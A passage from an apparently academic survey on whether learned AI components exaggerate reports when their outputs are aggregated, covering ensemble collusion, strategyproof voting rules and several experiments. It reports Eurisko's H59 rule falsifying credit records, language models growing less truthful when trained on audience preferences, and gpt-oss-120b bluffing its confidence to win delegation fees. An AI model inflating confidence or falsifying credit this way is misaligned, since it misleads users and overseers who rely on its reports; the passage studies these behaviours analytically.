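A theory's influence also depends on which states the system visits. Ecoffet and Lehman construct a case in which this dependence prevents variance voting from settling on a policy. Two theories with equal credences favor different first actions, and each action leads to a different second decision. If the system takes the action theory 2 favors, the variances are 1,252 for theory 1 and 1,300 for theory 2. Theory 1's votes weigh slightly more because its variance is lower, so the system switches to the action theory 1 favors. That action leads to the other second decision, where the variances are reversed, and the system switches back. Ecoffet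 and Lehman did not see this cycle in their trolley experiments, and they suggest that a method that can learn to choose at random would avoid it.

### What a shared loss leaves undetermined

Reading values from components also requires each component to have its own training target. Suppose a designer instead trained A and B together by comparing the *sum* of their Q-values with the total reward. The correct total for left is 10, which training could reach with 10 from A and 0 from B, or with 1,010 from A and −1,000 from B. The system would behave identically either way, but A's output would no longer show what left is worth to A.

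The same problem arises when a designer trains an ensemble on the error of its average prediction. Let *y* be the correct answer, *f*ⱼ the prediction of member *j*, and *f̄* the average prediction of *M* members. Each member's error is the sum of two parts:

*f*ⱼ − *y* = (*f*ⱼ − *f̄*) + (*f̄* − *y*)

If we square both sides and average over the members, the cross term disappears, because the differences from the average add up to zero. Rearranging gives

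(*f̄* − *y*)² = (1/*M*) Σⱼ (*f*ⱼ − *y*)² − (1/*M*) Σⱼ (*f*ⱼ − *f̄*)²

The ensemble's loss is therefore the average loss of its members minus their diversity, which measures how much they disagree. If the correct answer is 5 and two members predict 4 and 6, the average loss is 1, the diversity is 1, and the ensemble's loss is 0. If they predict −95 and 105, the average loss and the diversity are both 10,000, and the ensemble's loss is still 0.

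In *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (2023), Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues define diversity as this difference for other loss functions too, and argue that joint training can inflate it artificially. Members shift their predictions in opposite directions, and the shifts cancel in the average. The researchers call this learner collusion, although the members share one loss and none gains at another's expense.

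To study it, they trained ensembles on a mixture of the two losses,

(1 − β) × average member loss + β × ensemble loss,

so that β = 0 means independent training and β = 1 means fully joint training. They looked for three signs of collusion on four regression datasets:

- Diversity stayed fairly low for most values of β, but rose sharply as β approached 1, often to well above the ensemble's squared error.
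- At β = 1, about half of the diversity typically came from constant shifts, with some members always predicting too high and others too low. Subtracting these shifts left the ensemble's predictions unchanged.
- Removing a few members at random after training increased the error much more when β was close to 1, because the remaining shifts no longer cancelled out.

The jointly trained ensembles also performed worse on new data. On ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, independently trained ensembles were more accurate for all eight network designs. Five ResNet-18 networks reached 68.1 per cent accuracy when trained independently and 62.7 per cent when trained jointly, and five SqueezeNets reached 56.3 and 42.7 per cent. On the smaller CIFAR image sets, the gap between training loss and test loss was consistently larger with joint training. Jeffares and colleagues conclude that the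 artificial diversity does not carry over to new data.

### Other explanations for the failure of joint training

Özdogan, Bronstein and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art*, dispute this explanation. They point out that if the members' predictions move apart while the ensemble's loss stays the same, the average member loss must rise by exactly as much as the diversity. Joint training therefore neither rewards nor penalizes members for inflating their disagreement.

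They also found a case where joint training works. They trained a single network to identify speech sounds from noisy recordings of brain activity, using several recordings of each sound. The network scored the possible sounds for each recording, and training applied the loss only to the average of these scores. With 100 recordings per sound, its accuracy was 64 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for a network they trained on single recordings and whose outputs they averaged afterwards. Joint training was the best method in six of seven settings, but it did worse than averaging afterwards in the seventh, where a person imagined saying digits.

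The network's outputs for single recordings nevertheless became extreme. For the speech sounds, it gave its top answer an average probability of 0.66, compared with 0.08 for the network trained on single recordings. Its probabilities for single recordings were also a consistently worse guide than the other network's to how often the answer was right, though its group predictions tended to be more reliable. A designer could trust the combined output but could not use the individual outputs as measures of confidence.

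*Improving the Optimisation Landscape for Particle Mixtures* (Lin, Frazier and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure of joint training to optimization. In one test, a jointly trained ensemble of language models had a higher loss even on its training data, so poor generalization could not fully explain the failure.

When an ensemble averages its members' probabilities and trains on the logarithm of the result, each member learns from an example in proportion to its share of the total probability given to the correct answer. If one member gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.01, the second gets about 1 per cent of the training signal, although it has more to learn. Lin and colleagues trained eight versions of a Llama model together on multiple-choice questions, and one version's share was below 1 per cent on three-quarters of the test questions.

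Their remedy gives the members' individual losses a small weight, so every member gets some training signal from every example. With a weight of 0.1, the ensembles had a lower loss on new questions for all four language models tested. The objective is the same mixture Jeffares and colleagues used, with β at 0.9.

Even so, an ensemble can succeed even though its members' individual outputs are misleading. Lin and colleagues tested a problem in which each input is a point in a square. The correct label is always 1 in one quarter of the square, always 0 in the opposite quarter, and a coin toss in the other two. Each member was too simple to represent this pattern alone. With a weight of 0.01 on the individual losses, all 24 runs with eight members found the best solution, in which half the members divide the square horizontally and the other half vertically. In each coin-toss quarter, four members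 assign label 1 a probability near 1 and four assign it a probability near 0, so their average is close to the correct probability of one half.

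## Whether learned components do exaggerate

Training can reward exaggeration when a component controls its report, learns from its own objective and has a stake in the combined decision. Few experiments directly test whether components then learn to exaggerate. Shabadi and Mallik's policies overbid when bids carried no penalty, and Ecoffet and Lehman's subagents learned to vote tactically under Nash voting. Learner collusion does not meet the three conditions, and no component learns to misreport in the experiments with scaled gradients.

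### A rule that credited itself

An early case comes from symbolic AI. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes a program that searched for new concepts in fields such as number theory, chip design and a naval war game, and for new heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided its search. Each heuristic had a Worth of up to 1,000, which reflected how useful it had been, and the program preferred heuristics with a higher Worth, other things being equal.

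One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, H59, soon reached a Worth of 999. Lenat could not see what was so good about it, so he monitored it and found that whenever the program made a new conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. H59 raised its Worth by falsifying the record from which the program assigned credit, rather than by changing the number directly.

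This roughly fits the three conditions. H59 could alter the record, the credit went to H59 alone, and a higher Worth gave a rule more influence over what the program did next. But H59 claimed credit for past discoveries, whereas a component that exaggerates overstates the value of an option. The scoring was also partly manual. In the war-game runs, Lenat reviewed the results about every 12 hours of machine time, deleting heuristics that seemed invalid and rewarding good ones. The account of H59 is a single paragraph and gives no measurement of how much the rule's inflated Worth changed the program's behaviour.

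Eurisko's rules could modify the program's code, including any safeguard written in it. To take the record out of their control, Lenat moved some of the code into a small section that the rest of the system could not change.

### Networks trained to manipulate votes

H59 needed no information about the other rules. Whether a false vote is profitable usually depends on how the others vote, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem leaves open whether a learner could find a profitable one without seeing their ballots. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) trained more than 100,000 neural networks of 26 sizes to try this in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates.

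Each network cast one vote, and all the other voters were sincere. The network received the value its voter placed on each candidate and one of six summaries of the electorate's true preferences:

- the number of first choices each candidate had
- the order of the candidates by first choices
- the winner or winners if everyone voted sincerely
- which candidate beat which in head-to-head majority votes
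- the margins of those head-to-head votes
- the order of those margins by size, without the numbers

None of these reveals the individual ballots. The network's output was a probability for every possible ranking, including the sincere one.

The researchers tested eight voting methods. Three are plurality, the Borda count and instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices. The other five are Condorcet methods, which elect any candidate who beats each of the others head-to-head but differ in what they do when no such candidate exists. Minimax then picks the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is the narrowest, while Black's method uses the Borda count. The remaining three are Nanson, Split Cycle and Stable Voting.

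Holliday and colleagues measured a network's success by how much its vote improved the outcome for its voter compared with a sincere vote, divided by the difference in value between the voter's best and worst candidates. A vote that changed the winner from the worst candidate to the best would score 1, and a vote that made the outcome worse would score below zero.

For two of the three ways of generating electorates, large enough networks learned to profit from false votes under all eight voting methods when given only who beat whom. Adding the margins helped substantially only against Borda and Black's method. First-choice counts were useful against plurality, but with six candidates they were almost useless against the other methods.

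The Borda example with the actions *p*, *q*, *r* and *s* shows how such sparse information can be enough. The first component's true ranking is *p*, *q*, *r*, *s*, but *q* wins. In head-to-head votes, *q* beats every other action and *s* loses to them all. From these results alone, a network could learn to rank *q* last, because *q* is the main rival to *p*, and *s* second, because extra points for *s* are harmless. With that ballot, *p* wins. Putting *r* second instead would only tie *p* with *r*.

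Under Minimax, the same component cannot make *p* win outright. It can at most force a three-way tie by ranking *r* above *q*, so that *r* beats *q*, *q* beats *p* and *p* beats *r*, each by one vote. A random draw may then select *r*, which is worse for the component than *q*. Manipulation therefore helps on average only if the component's gain from getting *p* instead of *q* is larger than its loss from getting *r* instead of *q*.

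Minimax and Split Cycle were the most resistant to manipulation overall. In the third type of electorate, where voters and candidates were points on a plane and voters preferred nearby candidates, even the best networks failed to profit from manipulating Minimax, Split Cycle or Nanson. Borda was among the easiest methods to exploit, and small networks could exploit it.

Instant runoff was harder to exploit than the theory of manipulation suggests. A voter with full information could gain more under it than under some other methods, but networks with limited information mostly captured little of that gain. Networks that knew only which candidates would win if everyone voted sincerely captured 30 to 40 per cent of it at best. With the same information, their average results against Minimax and Split Cycle were negative or barely positive. More candidates also made learning harder. As the number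 rose from three to six, a fully informed voter could gain more, but the networks captured a smaller share of that gain.

Each of these networks controlled its ballot, served one voter's preferences and could change the winner. The researchers calculated the best ballots for each training election in advance, with full information, and trained the networks to assign them a high probability, so the networks did not discover the false votes by trial and error. The study therefore shows that a small network can learn misreports that benefit its voter without seeing the other ballots, but not whether it would learn them from reward alone. Holliday and colleagues plan a reinforcement learning version, and list as open questions what happens when every voter is strategic and whether the group as a whole loses.

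### Language models trained on an audience's choices

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models on the decisions of simulated readers. Two models with eight billion parameters each, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. Another language model played twenty simulated readers, who compared two versions of each message. El and Zou then fine-tuned the writing model on the version that most readers preferred. In a variant of the method, the writing model also learned to predict the readers' comments.

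Another model checked the messages against the original product description, biography or article. The table shows the percentage of messages it flagged as false or misleading.

| | Before training | Trained on preferred versions | Trained on comments too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| Qwen, elections | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| Qwen, social media | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| Llama, sales | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
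| Llama, elections | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Llama, social media | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

Falsehoods became more common in five of the six cases, even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful. The largest increase was from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent of messages, which El and Zou report as a rise of 188.6 per cent. In one sales example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description did not mention silicone.

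It is less certain that the models became less truthful because falsehoods won over readers. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. Qwen's misleading sales pitches increased by 57 per cent under the simpler method, yet its pitches won only 50.08 per cent of comparisons with those of the untrained model. The untrained model is the only baseline, so some of the change could be a side effect of fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on randomly chosen messages would have helped to show how much. At least one gain in persuasiveness was real, since people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

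The writers controlled their messages, and training favoured whatever won the audience's choice, so the three conditions hold approximately. However, nothing combined the two messages into one decision. El and Zou also did not separately measure what the models had learned about each product, so a false claim might be an exaggeration or an ordinary mistake.

### A model paid for being chosen

Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, avoided this ambiguity by telling a model its true chance of success. The model, gpt-oss-120b, plays an agent that a user can hire for two tasks in succession. Its chance of success is 85 per cent on an easy task and 15 per cent on a hard one, and it reports one of these figures to the user. The user can then pay 0.10 to delegate the task, or complete it alone at a cost of 0.50. A completed task is worth 1 to the user.

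Delegating is therefore worthwhile if the chance of success is above 60 per cent. Compared with doing the work alone, the user gains 0.25 on average by delegating an easy task and loses 0.45 by delegating a hard one. The agent collects the fee whether it succeeds or fails, so it has a reason to bluff by reporting 85 per cent on a hard task. But if it bluffs, the user may see it fail and not hire it again.

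Arghal and colleagues prove that consistently honest reporting is not an equilibrium. If the user expected honesty, a failure after a confident report would look like bad luck, and a bluff would cost the agent nothing. How often the agent should bluff depends on the user's initial beliefs about its honesty and ability. If the user would still trust it after a failure, the agent should bluff on every hard task. If a failure would destroy that trust, the agent has to weigh the fee now against an 85 per cent chance of losing the next one. With a weight of δ on the first fee and 1 − δ on the second, always bluffing is worthwhile only when

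δ > 0.85 × (1 − δ),

or when δ is above about 0.46. Below that, the equilibrium agent bluffs on only some hard tasks.

The researchers tested 25 combinations of the user's beliefs with four values of δ. The table compares the equilibrium prediction with the percentage of hard tasks on which the model bluffed.

| | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.25 | δ = 0.45 | δ = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust survives a failure, predicted | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
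| Trust survives a failure, measured | 55 | 64 | 58 | 75 |
| Failure destroys trust, predicted | 57 | 57 | 57 | 100 |
| Failure destroys trust, measured | 57 | 59 | 53 | 69 |

Across all combinations, including some in which the user would never delegate, the model bluffed on 56 per cent of hard tasks, but it reported low confidence on fewer than 2 per cent of easy tasks.

The model exaggerated a great deal, but less than the equilibrium predicts. It also bluffed more at the highest δ even when the user would have kept trusting it after a failure, so δ should have made no difference. Its payoff estimates explain much of this. The prompt asked it to estimate its payoffs from each report before choosing one, and when the totals differed, it chose the report with the higher total 95 per cent of the time. But the estimates were too pessimistic. They implied a 68 per cent chance that the user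 would delegate after a confident report in cases where the user was certain to do so, and they included less than half of the second fee where it was guaranteed. More accurate estimates of the user's behaviour would probably have led to more bluffing.

In a second experiment, the model answered multiple-choice mathematics questions without being told its chance of success. When the researchers simply asked for its confidence, its stated confidence exceeded its accuracy by 9.6 percentage points on average. In the game, the gap was 19.2 points. The reports also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. The model's average confidence was 28.5 points higher on correct answers than on incorrect ones when the researchers simply asked, but only 13.9 points higher in the game.

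Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who took the reports from the first experiment at face value would lose 68 per cent of the gains from delegation. A user who knew exactly how often the agent bluffs would still lose about 48 per cent of the gains, or about 71 per cent of the original loss, because a bluff looks the same as a truthful report of 85 per cent.

The model controlled its report, and its payoff depended on the user's decision. But the payoff was only stated in the prompt, and no training took place. The prompt also described the model as a "strategic" agent whose signal need not match its true probability of success. This is evidence that a language model will exaggerate when it is given information showing that exaggeration raises its payoff. How often it does so depends on the wording, since the model bluffed on between 56 and 86 per cent of hard tasks across five versions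 of the prompt. The model also advised a single user on its own, not as part of an ensemble, so no other component's report could outweigh or contradict its own.

### Testing language models as voters

Finding a false vote that helps the voter takes more calculation than inflating a confidence report. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a benchmark that tests whether language models can do it. A model receives a true ranking of three to five candidates, the ballots of four other voters, the voting rule and the tie-breaking order. After the model votes, a program checks every ballot the model could have cast, at most 120, and identifies those that would have produced a winner higher in its true ranking.

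The benchmark has 600 elections under five voting rules. In exactly half of them, no false vote can help, so the benchmark can distinguish a model that works out whether a false vote would help from one that votes falsely regardless. Four versions of the prompt ask the model to vote sincerely, to get the best winner it can, to remember that honest voting matters, or to act as an expert in voting theory.

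Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues report baseline results but no scores for language models. A sincere voter never finds a profitable false vote, and an exhaustive search always finds one if one exists. Random ballots succeed in 22 per cent of the elections where a profitable false vote exists, and they are insincere in 93 per cent of the elections where none does. They succeed more often under instant runoff (30 per cent) than under Borda (13 per cent), although Holliday and colleagues' networks exploited Borda more easily. A model's score under each rule therefore has to be compared with the random baseline for that rule.

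Even a perfect score would show only that the model can vote strategically when the prompt gives it its preferences and all the other ballots. A component in training would have to learn from its own rewards which outputs benefit it.

### The case of ordinary ensembles

Sceptics can reply that most ensembles do not meet the three conditions. If a designer trains the members separately on a prediction loss and averages their outputs afterwards, a member cannot reduce its loss by influencing the average. The members may still be overconfident, for instance because they overfit their training data.

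Liu, in *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, found no benefit from guarding against strategic answers when combining language models' judgements. The Bayesian truth serum is a survey method that asks people to predict how others will answer and uses the predictions to reward truthful answers. Liu applied several versions to the judgements of four language models on 871 code review items, and every version was about one percentage point less accurate than a plain majority vote. Liu argues that the method's assumptions fit poorly because language models "are not strategic agents" and share much of their training data. It is reasonable to call models non-strategic when they have no stake in the vote, but they might behave differently if training rewarded them for the result.

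A language model trained separately may also give biased reports when it joins an ensemble. Developers commonly tune such models on human feedback, which can make them manipulative or sycophantic, as Arghal and colleagues note. If a model learned to sound sure because human raters liked it, it could carry that habit into the ensemble and inflate its reports there. As with other innocent overestimates, rescaling the model's confidence to match its past accuracy could correct this.

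### Large models trained inside the aggregate

None of these experiments trains a large model while its outputs are combined with other components' outputs. The components that learned to overbid or vote tactically while sharing control were much smaller networks in grid worlds and simple games.

A direct test could train several language models, each with its own reward, that report a confidence or a bid to a rule that combines the reports into a decision. The experimenter would train a control group the same way, except that the decision would ignore the report of the model being trained.

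Whether a learned component exaggerates would probably depend on how often its report affects the combined output. Suppose eleven models vote on whether an answer is correct, and one of them is rewarded whenever the verdict is "correct". Its vote changes the verdict only if the other ten split five to five. If each of those ten is right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, they tie in about 2.6 per cent of cases, so a false vote would rarely earn extra reward for training to reinforce. If the other ten were guessing, they would tie in about 25 per cent of cases. If the system averaged confidence scores instead, every report would move the output a little, giving training a steadier signal.

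A large model might not need many trials to learn to exaggerate, since gpt-oss-120b bluffed in the Confidence Game without any training on it. If a model in training can infer how the system will use its report, it could begin to exaggerate much sooner than a small network that relies on random variation. It is also unknown whether several such models learning at once would cancel out each other's exaggerations, or whether a model that learned to exaggerate in one group would continue after moving to another.

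## What resistance to exaggeration costs

For A and B, the middle action has a total value of 13. A random dictatorship chooses left, for a total of 10, or right, for a total of 8, so it averages 9. If the system adds up the reports instead, the total is 10 when only A exaggerates and 8 when only B does. When both exaggerate up to a cap, they can still get the middle action and its total of 13. Random dictatorship removes the incentive to exaggerate, but A and B do no better under it than if a coin toss decided which of them could exaggerate.

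Whether protection is worth buying depends on how much a strategyproof rule has to lose and how much damage exaggeration would do without it.

### The price in general

*Truthful Approximations to Range Voting* (Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen, 2013) works out what strategyproof rules can guarantee without payments. It scales each voter's values so that their worst option is 0 and their best is 1, then compares a rule's expected total with the highest total any option achieves, in the worst case for the rule. With two options, a majority vote always achieves the highest total. With three options and many voters, letting a randomly drawn voter choose guarantees only about half of the highest total. The best strategyproof rule that uses only rankings guarantees between 61.6 and 64.1 per cent, and no strategyproof rule of any kind can guarantee 94 per cent.

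Using the numbers as well as the rankings helps a little. The quadratic lottery, which Feige and Tennenholtz devised, draws one component and looks at the scaled value α that it reports for its second choice. With three options, the rule takes the component's favourite with probability (4 − α²)/6, its second choice with probability (1 + 2α)/6 and its last choice with probability (1 − α)²/6. If the true value is α and the component reports *r*, it expects

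(4 − *r*² + α(1 + 2*r*))/6,

which is highest when *r* equals α. The squared term punishes overstatement and understatement alike, as it does in a squared-loss score. On this scale, the middle action is worth 0.6 to A and 0.875 to B, and the lottery's average total in the original units is about 10.7, compared with 9 for the plain draw. In return, the rule occasionally takes the action that the drawn component likes least. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen show that a mixture of this lottery and the plain draw guarantees more than 66 per cent, which no rule based on rankings can match.

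The guarantees shrink quickly as options are added. For *m* options and many voters, the plain draw guarantees a share of the best total proportional to 1/*m*. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen found a rule that guarantees a share of at least 0.37 × *m*^(−3/4), which is 0.037 per cent for 10,000 options. *Maximization of Relative Social Welfare on Truthful Cardinal Voting Schemes* (2019) improves the guarantee to the order of *m*^(−2/3), the best order that any rule based on rankings can achieve.

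Real disagreements may be much milder than the worst case. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that, without a common scale, a random dictatorship can lose almost all of the best possible total welfare when a few people care intensely about something and a large majority leans slightly the other way. The paper also fits preferences to people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses. In all four datasets, the random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best total because the disagreements were not this lopsided.

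### Strategic labelers

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* studies what is lost by guarding against exaggeration when developers train a system on people's judgements. Each of *k* labelers has a reward function that is a weighted sum of known features of the system's behaviour. Each labeler compares *n* pairs of behaviours and marks one in each pair as better. The labels are noisy, but a labeler is more likely to mark the better behaviour when the difference in reward is larger. A strategic labeler answers as if their weights were different. The goal is to maximize the labelers' average reward.

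In one of the paper's examples, one labeler cares only about feature 1 and another only about feature 2. Response X has 0.5 of each feature, and response Y has 0.75 of feature 1 and none of feature 2. X's total reward is 1, and Y's is 0.75. But if the first labeler pretends to dislike feature 2 as much as they like feature 1, the reported total for X drops to 0.5 and the system chooses Y. The first labeler's reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second labeler's falls from 0.5 to 0.

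A single labeler can do far more damage than this. Suppose four labelers each give feature 1 a weight of 0.25, and a fifth gives feature 2 a weight of 1. X has almost 1 unit of feature 1 and nothing else. Y has 0.01 units of feature 2 and slightly more of feature 3 than X has of feature 1. Nobody cares about feature 3, but if the fifth labeler claims to care only about it, with a weight of 1, Y wins. The true total falls from almost 1 to 0.01. The false weight is no larger than the true one, so a limit on the size of reports would not have helped.

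A strategyproof method would stop the exaggeration, but with *k* labelers it loses at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the best achievable reward in the worst case, or 90 per cent with ten labelers. The proof converts an election into a labeling problem. Each labeler values their favourite action at 1, their second choice at slightly less than 1, and the rest at close to 0. A strategyproof learning method then also works as a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a method that does not use chance must either have a dictator or have at most two actions it can ever choose.

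If there is a dictator, suppose the dictator ranks *x* first and *y* second, while everyone else ranks *y* first and *x* last. The method chooses *x*, for a total of about 1, when *y* would have given about *k*. If the method only ever chooses between two actions, it loses almost all of the achievable total when every labeler ranks both of them near the bottom.

In the paper's example for methods that use chance, every labeler has a different favourite and the same second choice, *y*. A random dictatorship never chooses *y*, so it again gets about 1 instead of *k*. But this example does not cover every strategyproof lottery. Gibbard's 1977 theorem also allows a rule that picks one labeler at random and then tosses a coin between that labeler's top two actions, and this rule would choose *y* half the time.

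Moving *y* further down the rankings closes the gap for rules that use only rankings. Suppose each labeler values 100 actions at almost 1, ranking *y* hundredth, behind 99 that nobody else values. A strategyproof rule that treats all actions alike can't make a labeler's lower choice more likely than a higher one, so when it draws one labeler, it chooses *y* at most 1 per cent of the time. Rules that combine chance with numerical reports are harder to rule out because fully describing the strategyproof ones is a long-standing open problem, as Wojtowicz and colleagues note.

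### The pessimistic median

The researchers avoid the impossibility result by restricting the problem. They assume that the system can set each feature to any level in its range, whatever the levels of the others. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Estimate each labeler's weights from their labels.
2. Put a margin of error around each estimate.
3. Take the median weight for each feature, for every combination of weights within the margins.
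4. Score each policy by its reward under the least favourable of these medians, and choose the policy with the highest score.

Taking the median of labelers' reported weights for each feature is strategyproof if the system knows those weights exactly. The best policy raises a feature as far as possible when its median weight is positive and lowers it as far as possible when the median is negative, so only the median's sign matters. A labeler who wants more of a feature gains nothing by reporting a weight of 100 instead of 1, and reporting a negative weight can only make the outcome worse for them.

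With a limited number of labels, estimation errors can change the sign of a median, so the guarantee is only approximate. With high probability, a labeler can gain at most an amount proportional to κ√(*d*/*n*), ignoring logarithmic factors. *d* is the number of features and *n* is the number of comparisons, so four times as many comparisons would halve the limit. κ is larger when the labeler's comparisons give less information about some of the policies the system could choose. It depends on all these policies because a false report could lead the system to any of them.

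If the labelers are truthful, the average reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to

√(*d*/*k*) + *c* × *k*√(*d*/*n*),

again ignoring logarithmic factors, where *c* depends on how well the comparisons cover the best policy. Doubling the number of labelers therefore means collecting four times as many comparisons from each of them to stop the second term from growing.

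The first term is the loss from using a median instead of an average. Adding labelers shrinks it only if their median weight approaches their average weight, as happens when the weights are spread symmetrically. If two-thirds of the labelers give a feature a weight of −0.1 and the rest give it a weight of 1, the average is about 0.27 but the median is −0.1, so the system pushes the feature in the wrong direction however many labelers it has.

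### From labelers to components

The impossibility result also applies to learned components, because the proof does not assume that the labelers are human. With two components, the worst-case loss is at least half of the best total, and with five it is at least 80 per cent.

The algorithm is harder to apply to learned components. They can submit their weights directly, which removes the estimation error and makes the median exactly strategyproof. But a system may have only a few components, and the median of a few weights can be far from their average. With two components, the median is usually defined as their average, so the incentive to exaggerate returns.

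The assumption about features also fails when the system has to choose one action. If the features are the probabilities of choosing left, middle and right, raising one means lowering another. The assumption is more realistic when the components control separate settings, such as the temperature and lighting of a room.

The designer can also use payments. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen rule them out because they are often impractical with people, but that objection does not apply to learned components. Their paper points out that a system can achieve the full total with VCG payments.

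### Ranking whole policies

*Policy Aggregation* keeps ordinary voting rules but removes the advantage of inflating one's rewards. A voting rule requires each component's ranking of the policies, and there are far too many policies to list. The paper therefore describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. Together these descriptions form a many-sided solid, and a policy's rank for a component is the share of the solid's volume made up of policies that give that component less reward. Doubling a component's rewards doesn't change any of the ranks.

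When A and B make a single decision, the solid is a triangle that contains every lottery over left, middle and right. A ranks the middle action above 60 per cent of the triangle, and B ranks it above 87.5 per cent. A volume version of the Borda count adds these shares and selects the middle action.

Another rule, max-quantile, selects the policy that maximises the lowest share of alternatives any component ranks below it. Here that policy is a lottery that takes the middle action 89 per cent of the time and the left action 11 per cent. Each component ranks this lottery above about 69 per cent of the triangle, and the expected total is 12.7. For any number of components, there is provably a policy that every component ranks above at least 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the alternatives.

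These rules still reward some false reports. Under max-quantile, if A leaves its reports for left and right unchanged but reports 2 instead of 6 for the middle action, the probability of left doubles to 23 per cent. A's expected value rises from 6.46 to 6.91 and B's falls from 6.20 to 5.41. If the researchers' conjecture about policies is right, every reasonable rule rewards some false reports, but this one lowers the pair's combined expected value by only about 0.3 points, much less than the 4 points they would lose under a random dictatorship.

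The researchers tested the rules on a simulated system that inspects five warehouses, one at a time. Each agent cared about incidents at particular warehouses and measured them on its own scale. When five agents each cared about a different warehouse, adding up their rewards almost ignored one agent. The geometric mean of the agents' rewards, each rescaled to between 0 and 1, was 0.05 under addition and 0.54 under max-quantile. None of the agents misreported, so the test measures harm from mismatched scales, not from strategy.

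Volume ranking also takes a lot of computation. For a problem with 243 states and six actions, the researchers sampled 500,000 policies, which took up to two hours on 20 parallel processes. They also proved that even finding an approximate winner is intractable in general for a policy version of plurality voting.

The researchers suggest defending against manipulation by inferring rewards from behaviour. This suits volume ranking, because behaviour cannot reveal the scale of a reward function and volume ranking does not need it. Inferring rewards makes most sense for people or for components from another developer. A designer who wrote a component's reward function can calculate its ranking of policies directly, so the component has no report to exaggerate.

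### Weighted sums and coalitions

Richard Ngo argues that the incentive to exaggerate should change how we think about agents in general. In his view, which he calls coalitional agency, an agent consists of subagents that both cooperate and compete. The standard way to combine them is to maximize a weighted average of their utilities. Ngo objects that this is not incentive-compatible, because the usual way to learn a subagent's utilities is to ask, and the subagent can lie. Subagents that cannot verify each other's honesty would be better off agreeing on a procedure that is in each one's interest to follow.

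Ngo proposes different procedures for different kinds of disagreement. Subagents would settle disagreements about facts in a prediction market, where they trade bets on what will happen. They would choose actions by auction, along the lines of Oesterheld and colleagues' theory. No later event can settle a bet about values, so Ngo favours settling disagreements about values by a vote with a random draw, as in Newberry and Ord's parliament. Ngo presents this as a tentative sketch and acknowledges that incentive-compatible procedures are hard to design and that bargaining before a draw rewards extreme opening demands.

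The main theoretical argument against giving up the weighted average is a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. If a group's preferences over lotteries satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, and the group is indifferent between two prospects whenever all its members are, then it must rank prospects by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. A group that ranks them any other way violates one of these conditions. Wojtowicz and colleagues use the theorem to justify their reliance on weighted sums.

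In Ngo's example, two agents, Alice and Bob, each value cake in proportion to how much they get. A weighted sum gives all the cake to whichever of them has more weight. If their weights are equal, the sum is the same however the cake is divided, so it cannot favour a fair coin toss over giving the cake to Alice. A group that preferred the toss to either result would violate the independence axiom, which implies that a lottery is never better than all of its prizes. Once the coin had landed in Alice's favour, the group would also have the same reason to toss it again. Ngo replies, drawing on the researcher Scott Garrabrant, that rational agents should be able to commit in advance to a fair procedure and stick to its result.

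Another objection is that rational subagents would never settle for an outcome if another was better for all of them. Outcomes that cannot be improved in this way maximize some weighted sum of the subagents' utilities, if necessary with a coin toss to break ties. The random draw between A and B can be improved, since both subagents would do better with the middle action. Ngo answers that this argument assumes idealized bargaining. In practice, each side would exaggerate how hard it is to satisfy, and a side that expected to get nothing would have reason to break the agreement.

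Ngo's argument assumes that the group must rely on what its members report. If a designer can read accurate values from learned components, the weighted sum can be computed without relying on reports. If the components do choose their reports, Ngo is right that the sum of the reports may be very different from the sum of the true values, and Harsanyi's theorem gives no reason to maximize the sum of the reports. But incentive compatibility does not always require giving up the sum of true values, since VCG payments can achieve both for a single decision. Incentive compatibility and maximizing the true sum therefore conflict mainly when payments are unavailable.

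### The rules compared

| Rule | What a component can gain by exaggerating | What information is lost | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum or average | Often a lot, especially without a cap | None if reports are truthful; strength of preference if they all go to the cap | Common units |
| Median of targets | Nothing, acting alone | How far the other targets are from the median | A single peak on a line, or settings that can vary separately |
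| Vote by ranking | Sometimes a better outcome, by changing the order | Strength of preference | Components can rank the options |
| Volume ranking of policies | Nothing by rescaling; sometimes a little by changing the ratios between values | How much is at stake for each component | The system can calculate how each component values every policy |
| Random dictatorship | Nothing in a single decision | Everything except one component's favourite | Reports do not affect the odds of the draw |
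| VCG payments | Nothing alone, but groups can gain | None | Common units, and payments that count in training |
| Proper scoring | Nothing, if the score is the only reward | None for forecasts that the system can check | Observable outcomes |
| Reading Q-values | Nothing, because components choose no reports | None | Common units, and training for accuracy alone |

### When exaggeration is cheaper to tolerate

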